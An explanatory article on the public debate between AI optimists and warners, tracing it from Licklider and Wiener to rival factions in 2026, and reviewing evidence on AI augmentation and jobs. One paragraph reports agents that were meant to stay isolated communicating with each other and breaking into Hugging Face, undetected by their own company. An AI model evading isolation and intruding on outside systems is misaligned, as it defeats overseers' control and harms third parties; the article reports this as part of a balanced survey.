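# Optimists and warners: the debate over AI's promise and peril, and over what AI can really do

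## Who are the optimists and the warners, and where did the split come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as using language, recognising pictures, proving theorems and writing programs. People who argue in public about where it is heading divide roughly into optimists, who expect its benefits to far outweigh its harms, and warners, who think its dangers are grave and that most people underrate them. Those dangers range from biased decisions and lost jobs to machines that escape human control and, in the darkest forecasts, human extinction. Both outlooks go back to about 1960. By September 2026 the debate had drawn in the heads of the largest AI companies, senators of both American parties and the president.

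An AI model is a program created through training instead of being written line by line. Its developers start with a network of very many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure alters them until the network's output fits a large body of examples. A language model, the kind behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is trained on text, and its basic exercise is predicting what comes next. The magazine Prospect described one such body of text, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which draws on 15 million websites. Its leading sources include Google's patent database, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers.

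An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using software tools, to complete a task. Programmers were early users of agents. The journalist Jesse Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that many of them now supervise agents that write the code, and that those agents can start other agents to help.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Neither term has a settled meaning. The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* describes alignment as keeping AI from outsmarting people, which is a different aim. Some writers reserve "superintelligence" for a machine that surpasses all of humanity combined, so two people who disagree about how near it is may be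 talking about different machines.

### Two traditions from around 1960

*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in March 1960, is a convenient starting point for the hopeful tradition. It predicted a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider thought this would help because he had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once had to compare six sets of measurements of how intelligible speech is against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. Licklider admitted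 that one person's record was weak evidence, but a machine could plausibly have saved him much of this kind of work.

Licklider, one of the founders of the hopeful tradition, did not expect the partnership to last, though. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered its exclusive province, and he conceded the distant future of thinking to them. That premise frightens many warners today. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it ("The 15 may be 10 or 500"), and he expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in history.

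Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave this tradition its vocabulary. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. His example was an architect using a three-foot-wide screen to design a building on a hillside. The computer, which Engelbart called the architect's "clerk", calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

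Two months after Licklider's paper, *Science* published the founding text of the other tradition, Wiener's (1960) *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He warned in the paper's subtitle that learning machines may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". He was particularly worried about a mismatch of purposes. A machine playing a war game by badly chosen rules, for example, might win on points but lose the country. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes this passage because it comes so close to the concerns of the forum, where people worked out much of the later argument about AI risk.

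In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human ability would fall far behind. Good thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened his article by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early, which would put him among the accelerationists of 2026, though histories of the warning side often claim him because of his proviso about control.

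Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had different fears. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some decisions require human experience and wisdom, and that people should not hand these decisions to computers, however capable computers become. Today's safety warners, who fear a loss of control, follow Wiener and Good. The present-harm critics, who object to what companies and governments already do with AI, are closer to Weizenbaum. The two groups have never got on especially well.

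### From Bostrom's book to the quarrel of 2026

Safety warnings reached a wide readership in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which combined Wiener's worry about purposes with Good's worry about runaway improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who, in Singal's phrase, "defected from the optimists' camp", had been making a similar case for years.

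The same fears helped to start two of the most important AI companies. According to a guide to the debate by the news agency AFP, published by Africanews in September 2026, OpenAI's backers founded it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI because he felt it was not taking the dangers seriously enough, and he co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year both sides had published manifestos. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied with three co-authors that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harms companies were already causing. In May the heads of OpenAI,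 Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered the warners with two essays, "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". That November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Prospect presented the episode as a clash between people who feared AI would destroy humanity and people who wanted the technology sooner.

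The 2026 dispute grew out of several incidents. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and publicly accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay. Altman agreed with him, as did Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, but President Trump refused. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, which reprints a *New York Times* survey of the people involved, reports that the divisions hardened into rival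 factions that week.

### The camps

Accelerationists are optimists who want AI developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation. They include Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz; David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI; Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia; and Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. They expect AI to advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work, so they infer that delay leads to more deaths. Many also appeal to national interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Andreessen's view that the greatest risk of AI is that China, not the West, wins global dominance.

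The cautious builders develop advanced AI and ask for some oversight of it. They argue that the benefits justify going ahead, with guardrails to address the risks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls his position cautious optimism and compares the stakes to those of climate change. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has said that superintelligence is not worth pursuing unless it stays under human control. Altman usually belongs in this group, although his emphasis has shifted more than once. Amodei is the most alarmed of the group, and several published lists place him outside it.

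Safety warners mainly fear that advanced AI will escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in computing for work on neural networks, give the camp its scientific standing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote its bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tegmark is one of its organisers, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. The camp's core claim is that companies may build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

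Present-harm critics focus on the damage AI does now, which often happens because people trust it beyond its abilities. Gebru is the best known, and others include the philosopher Émile P. Torres and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. They point to biased facial recognition and hiring software, exploited workers, mass surveillance and the power of a few large firms. Some regard talk of extinction as a distraction that benefits those firms.

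Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and they reject the tendency of both utopians and pessimists to treat it as something like a separate species. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) clarifies that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable. The word still bothers some people who share their dislike of hype. The education writer Audrey Watters, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), treats the word itself as a rhetorical move.

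Populist critics are concerned mainly with power and livelihoods. On the right, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Senator Josh Hawley object to what AI companies may do to jobs and children. Bannon and Carlson also object to what the companies may do to religious tradition. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as a tool that "oligarchs" use to threaten working people. Bannon and Sanders spoke at the same conference in Washington in September 2026, where they agreed on little beyond the need for restraint.

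### Three published ways of sorting them

Writers have been sorting the participants in this debate into camps since at least 2023. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three factions, and Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) found at least three extremes. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) called the subgroups fluid and added that insiders sometimes disagree on basic definitions. Three classifications from 2026 each sort by a different property and place the same people in different groups.

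AFP's guide sorts people and companies mainly by attitude, into "doomers" (Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark, Yudkowsky), accelerationists (Andreessen, Sacks, Tan, Huang) and a cautious middle of large companies. This scheme is easy to remember, but it leaves out present-harm critics, populists and the normal-technology view. The guide also places Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, among the accelerationists because he dismisses existential danger. But LeCun also argues that current language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, which is not what the accelerationists tell investors.

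NPR's guide has six headings: effective accelerationists together with the "tech right", the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethics, and AI as a normal technology. It covers far more of the debate, but it mixes beliefs with social circles. Effective altruism, for example, is a movement that began with global poverty and moved towards risks to humanity's long-term future. According to the guide, effective altruists mostly fund safety work, while safetyists do it and campaign. Yet it lists Yudkowsky, who has done little besides safety work and campaigning, under effective altruism. Sanders, a socialist, is listed under the populist right because he shared a stage with Bannon. NPR also lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with the tech right, while AFP puts the company under Altman in the cautious middle.

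The third scheme groups views by what they predict. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues presented it in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Believers in the dominance doctrine think that whoever first builds superintelligence will keep control of it and gain an overwhelming military and economic lead. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect a similar pace of progress but think people will lose control, and that extinction or permanent disempowerment will probably follow. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks while states, markets and humanity carry on in recognisable form.

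The scheme is based on two questions: will AI become overwhelmingly powerful, and if it does, can people keep control of it? Sorting people by their answers is more useful than sorting them by how hopeful or fearful they are. It also explains how someone can favour an AI race on one assumption and dread it on another.

The authors are not neutral, however. Two work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and two for Conjecture, an AI safety research company. Their sympathies may show in the weakest part of the scheme, the replacement doctrine, which covers nearly everyone who doubts both dominance and extinction. It groups Andreessen with people who expect mass unemployment. Its name implies that replacement is the norm, though some of the people it covers expect augmentation. The definition also fits one of its examples poorly. Amadori and colleagues say that replacement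 thinkers do not expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs autonomously, yet they include Amodei's essay on doubling the human lifespan and curing most diseases.

| Person | AFP, in Africanews | NPR, in Texas Public Radio | Amadori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | doomer | effective altruist | replacement, but cited under all three |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | doomer | effective altruist | extinction |
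| Geoffrey Hinton | doomer | safetyist | extinction |
| Marc Andreessen | accelerationist | tech right | replacement |
| Timnit Gebru | absent | AI ethics | absent |
| Steve Bannon | absent | populist right | absent |

The labels need some care, since "doomer" is mostly a word that opponents use. NPR notes that other factions apply it derisively to effective altruists, and Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Booster" is the equivalent jibe at optimists, and The Standard in Hong Kong printed the AFP guide under a headline that used both words, *Doomers and boosters*. By contrast, many accelerationists call themselves "accelerationists". Andreessen has even adopted "TESCREAList", from an acronym that Gebru and Torres coined as a criticism.

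### Why one line from hope to fear misleads

People in the field use the term p(doom) for the probability a person gives to AI destroying humanity, a number that seems suited to ranking everyone on a single scale. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of these estimates from Wikipedia: LeCun at 0 per cent, Amodei at 10 to 25, Hinton at 50 and Yudkowsky above 95. Amodei would rank as a moderate on this scale, but the figures do not all measure the same thing, since his includes deliberate misuse of AI by people.

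Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) quotes his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, along with what he expects if it doesn't happen: "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great." He holds two extreme expectations rather than a moderate one, and both rest on the belief that AI will soon be enormously capable. A machine that could compress decades of medical research into a few years could presumably also do enormous damage.

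Many optimists and safety warners share that belief about power. In Kokotajlo's scenario, as Prospect summarised it in 2025, AI makes people almost unbelievably prosperous and healthy, but its goals remain unknowable and dangerous. An accelerationist could fully accept the prediction of prosperity and health. Gebru and Torres trace both groups to one set of ideologies, including transhumanism (the hope of transcending human biological limits), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of distant generations. These shared origins do not make either group wrong, but they help explain why the industry calls its product both inevitable and possibly lethal, which Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* presents as bizarre.

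The normal-technology view does not fit on a line from optimists to warners either. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a highly autonomous superintelligence, which predictions of both utopia and catastrophe depend on, so their view is not a compromise between the two. Their 2025 guide has a section on why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Gebru is just as hard to place, because she is very worried about AI, but largely because people believe too much of what its makers claim for it.

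Whether someone is an optimist or a warner doesn't determine what they want done about AI. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Rikki Schlott describes moderating a debate between Tegmark and the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni, an optimist. Both wanted regulation, but Etzioni was terrified that frightened politicians would write it.

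## How is AI supposed to enhance what people can do, and has it?

Almost everyone uses aids to think. People write things down, use notation that others invented, follow procedures and look things up, and most of what they get done in a working day depends on these aids. Optimists argue that if better aids made people more capable in the past, a machine that helps with reasoning itself should increase their abilities much more.

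### Engelbart's theory of the augmented person

Engelbart worked out the theory behind this in the 1962 report that introduced the architect and the computer "clerk". People take in information through limited senses and act through limited "motor channels", such as the hands and voice, so he looked to improve what happens in between. He counted four kinds of help: language (including the concepts a person thinks in), tools, methods, and training in using the other three. He treated the person and these aids as a single system. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) quotes him still saying in 1987 that a culture gives a growing child "one big system that augments human capability".

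Engelbart insisted on treating tools, methods and training as a single system because a change in one part alters what the others can do. He imagined a writing machine that could copy passages out of old drafts almost instantly. With copying so easy, a writer could begin with a rough draft, rearrange it and keep several versions going, which is a different method of writing and not just faster typing. The new method would take practice, and practised writers would then want more features from the machine. Engelbart wanted his own researchers to be the first users of whatever they built, so that each improvement would speed up work on the next. His theory also implies that a new tool achieves little until methods and training adapt to it.

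### What Andreessen and Amodei promise

Andreessen makes the broadest modern version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a manifesto that Fortune (2023) put at 7,000 words. He credits intelligence with most of what people value and concludes that a technology that augments intelligence should improve all of it. He predicts that every child will have a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful", and that every scientist will have a collaborator that widens the scope of their research. This reasoning assumes that having an intelligent helper brings the same benefits as being intelligent. A pupil can learn algebra from a patient tutor, but one who gets the tutor to do the homework saves time without gaining the ability.

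Amodei makes a much more detailed case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks readers to assume "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

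Amodei then asks how much good extra intelligence would do. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and intelligence, too, stops helping when something else runs short. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster because a clever machine is waiting for them.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
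- Some systems are chaotic, and even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws hold however intelligent anyone is.

Amodei expects a revolution in biology despite this list, because he thinks a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most of them are techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of laboratory time, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most of these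 discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large population of AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that they would make them at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

He is very sceptical that a hundred years' progress could happen in one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Clinical trials worry him less than one might expect. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need enormous studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for Covid, which worked well, won approval in nine months. He also expects AI to help build better AI, as Good did in 1965, but he thinks the other shortages will limit the effect.

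Amodei's figure of one great discovery a year is his own estimate, and he offers no count to support it. The CRISPR example also looks stronger in hindsight, since nobody knows how many equally curious features of bacteria would have led nowhere. Still, he names the things that could prove him wrong, which Andreessen mostly does not do.

Amodei's essay also reverses Engelbart's arrangement, in which the computer worked for the architect. Amodei's "virtual biologist" designs the experiments and may tell people which ones to run, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Patients would gain enormously, but it is much less clear what the biologists would gain. Amodei, who has since warned of heavy job losses, expects people to stay valuable as long as AI does only 90 per cent of a job better than they do, because the remaining 10 per cent would expand to occupy them. He expects that to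 stop being true in the long run, and he says no one has yet done a good job of envisioning what should replace the present economy.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that workers have more bargaining power when machines extend their abilities than when machines imitate them. A builder with a bulldozer is worth far more to an employer than one with a shovel, and the employer still needs the builder, who can therefore insist on a share of the gains. If a machine can do everything the builder does, the builder can no longer bargain by threatening to leave, and most of the gains go to the machine's owner. A government could redistribute those gains, but the recipients would have little power to stop a later government from ending the payments. Brynjolfsson named the trap after Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass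 for a human.

Knowledge is central to his argument. A skilled worker's knowledge stays in the worker's head, so an employer who wants to use it has to keep the worker reasonably content. Once a company has turned that knowledge into software, the company can own and copy it, and do without the worker.

Brynjolfsson also believes that imitation creates less wealth in total. If the ancient Greeks had built machines to do all their work, including herding sheep, making pots and letting blood from the sick, they would have had plenty of leisure but still no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new things rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

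Firms may still prefer AI that imitates workers to AI that augments them. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and a manager can hand one task to a machine without changing the rest of the business, then easily measure the saving. Augmentation usually means reorganising the business. Researchers are also drawn to imitation, because a task that people already do is known to be possible. And company accounts leave out much of the cost of workers' lost income, which falls on their families and towns.

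Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power seems hard to rebut. His claim about total wealth is weaker, because it rests on two centuries in which machines could do only part of most jobs, and he himself warns that modern technologies are different. One of his later studies also shows that the two kinds of machine are harder to tell apart in practice than the essay suggests.

### Evidence from call centres

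Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who already had it with agents who did not. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Their 2023 draft covered 5,179 agents, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the average gain as about 14 per cent more issues resolved per hour. In that draft, novice and low-skilled agents gained 34 per cent, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. The journal version, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), gives an average gain of 15 per cent and reports that the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

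The most likely explanation is that the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their habits on to the other agents. This gave beginners the kind of augmentation Engelbart hoped for, but for the best agents it looks more like the Turing Trap, since the company now has a copy of much of what made them hard to replace.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a newer field experiment in customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how often they resolved the underlying problem, and it disrupted the work of the top performers.

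### Evidence from software

Some of the best data comes from programming, where tools record almost everything programmers do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of changes to a program submitted for review, and merging it adds them to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

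The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Some stricter methods gave a much smaller average effect, and one of those results was not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

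Engelbart's theory fits the timing well. Developers gained only about 12 per cent when they first took up AI, and needed roughly nine months of use to double that gain. The gain was about 44 per cent in collections of code begun since 2022, but small and not statistically significant in older ones. According to He and colleagues, this helps to reconcile earlier studies, including a trial by the research group METR in which AI slowed experienced developers by 19 per cent. That trial used mature code, and short studies miss the gains that come with practice.

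The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased more than routine maintenance did. However, the company was close to an ideal case, with no limit on its engineers' AI spending. Monthly spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

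Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined 7,524 merged pull requests in the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced developer could have produced unaided in 24 hours. But the finding relies on three AI models' estimates of how long the work would have taken a person, and Codex's contributors are not typical programmers.

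### Why finished products lag behind

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity much more than their releases of finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to reduce the chance that the comparison group was also using AI unnoticed. The simplest tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents supervised by the programmer brought the total gain to about 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to about 180 per cent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases rose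 by 30 per cent.

Comparing 180 per cent more commits with 30 per cent more releases overstates the gap a little. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents working alone, because such agents cannot release software themselves. For the two simpler kinds of tool, the fair comparison is between 140 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases, which is still a large gap.

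Demirer and colleagues explain the drop as a series of bottlenecks. Lines of code become files, then commits, then pull requests, and eventually a release, and people still have to make decisions at the later stages. Suppose AI multiplies the material reaching one stage by *A*, while the human effort at that stage stays the same. In their model, output from the stage is multiplied by

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

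Here *θ* measures how heavily the stage depends on incoming material, and *σ* measures how easily more material can make up for a shortage of human effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3 and means that extra material can hardly make up for the shortage at all. If *θ* is 0.5, for illustration, doubling the incoming code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by ten, or even supplying an infinite amount, raises output by only about 26 per cent, and the next stage reduces whatever gain remains.

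The model holds human effort fixed, but programmers who save time writing code can spend some of it reviewing. A company can also let AI do the reviewing, which is largely what happened at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Total pull requests there rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but this measure misses slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

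Another bottleneck lies outside the firm. Demirer and colleagues checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but people's use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, a programmer can be twice as productive by one reasonable measure without giving the public much more software that it wants.

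### Weaker teams, lost skills and chess

Pairing a person with an AI can also produce worse results than using one of them alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. To add anything, a person has to know when to overrule the AI, and someone who is worse at the task is probably worse at judging that too.

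Optimists can reply that most employers compare a worker who has AI with a worker who doesn't, and on that comparison AI helped. That is fair, but the argument gets weaker as AI improves and employers can realistically leave the person out. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors had no training in how to use GPT-4, so Engelbart might have predicted the result.

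Newer research is more favorable to human-AI collaboration. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They found that one person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two people without it, and that pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the best ideas. But the experiment mainly compared people working with and without AI, so it doesn't settle whether the people improved on what the AI could have done alone.

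A different worry is that people who rely on a machine get worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

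The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection while it is switched on, and a patient whose doctor always has it may well be better off. The loss of skill matters more when the AI fails, or when the human's only remaining job is to check its work. For example, a programmer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to review it.

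Chess is the warners' favourite example of a partnership that ended. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament of this kind, beating grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with a computer could matter more than a strong player or a powerful machine, which is close to what Engelbart had argued. But chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a human who overruled the best of them was usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, almost every game now ends in a draw. The useful partnership in chess lasted perhaps 15 to 20 years, close to the 15 years that Licklider had guessed for thinking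 in general.

Most work lacks the fixed rules and undisputed winner of chess, so the partnership may last much longer there. People can also learn from a machine they cannot beat. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go, dating back to 1950, and found that the quality of play rose markedly after AI overtook the best humans in 2016. Players also began trying moves that nobody had recorded before. They studied with the machine but played without it, and unlike the Polish doctors, they improved.

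## Will AI destroy more jobs than it creates?

When a tool makes workers more productive, their employer may hire more of them or decide it needs fewer. Economists try to work out which is more likely by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, matches payments to bills, chases missing receipts, prepares tax forms and explains the results to clients. A machine may do some of these tasks well and others badly or not at all.

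### Ten tasks, four of them automated

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes one force that reduces demand for labour and two that can increase it. Automation displaces people from particular tasks. It also makes the product cheaper, and if customers respond by buying more, employers need more people for the tasks that remain. Economists call this the productivity effect. New tasks that people do better than machines also increase demand for labour.

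Suppose 100 bookkeepers prepare 1,000 sets of accounts a month, and each set involves ten one-hour tasks. Software then takes over four of the tasks at almost no cost, so a set needs only six hours of human work. If clients still want 1,000 sets, 60 bookkeepers can do the work and 40 lose their jobs.

But competition between bookkeeping firms should also push the price down by about 40 per cent, and some small shops that never paid for proper accounts will start to. The number of bookkeepers needed is then

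$$L = 100 \times 0.6^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

Here *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Sales grow by a factor of 0.6 to the power −*ε*, and each set takes 0.6 times as much labour as before.

| Elasticity of demand | Sets of accounts sold each month | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 77 |
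| 1 | 1,667 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 167 |

New tasks could also add jobs. If all 1,000 clients started asking for two hours of cash-flow advice, the firms would need 80 bookkeepers instead of 60, even without new clients.

The example assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. A dominant firm might instead hold its price and keep the difference as profit, in which case demand would hardly grow. The example also counts only bookkeepers, but clients will spend the money they save on other things, which will support jobs elsewhere.

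Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the same rule for whole industries: automation adds jobs where the elasticity of demand is above 1 and removes them where it is below 1. So rapid progress isn't necessarily worse for employment than slow progress. If demand is elastic enough and people still do some of the tasks, faster automation creates jobs faster.

### Why past automation made work, and why warners expect a break

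Optimists rely heavily on history. ITIF's *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor, With James Bessen* (2020), a podcast from a pro-innovation Washington think tank, dismisses fears of mass unemployment as the work of "alarmists". It claims that new technology in textiles, steel and banking has "always" expanded the labour force.

Bessen's own research supports a more qualified claim. Rising productivity created jobs in American textile mills for a century and then destroyed them. Output per worker in cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but people bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Cloth had been so expensive that each fall in price led people to find new uses for it, such as curtains. Eventually people had about as much as they wanted, and Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13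 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. He finds similar declines for steel and cars. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition accounts for some of that loss.

Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Others, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service.

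The recent past is less encouraging than the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Even when total employment holds up, the people who lose jobs may not get the new ones. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, expects "disruptive transitions" to new industries and occupations rather than mass unemployment.

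Warners reply that earlier machines left other work for people to do. Farm workers moved into factories and factory workers' children moved into offices, and each move was to work that needed more thinking. If AI can think as well as people can, it may also take the new tasks as they appear. Warners usually compare workers to horses. The early railways increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get to the station, but cars, lorries and tractors later took over horses' work more generally and the horse population collapsed.

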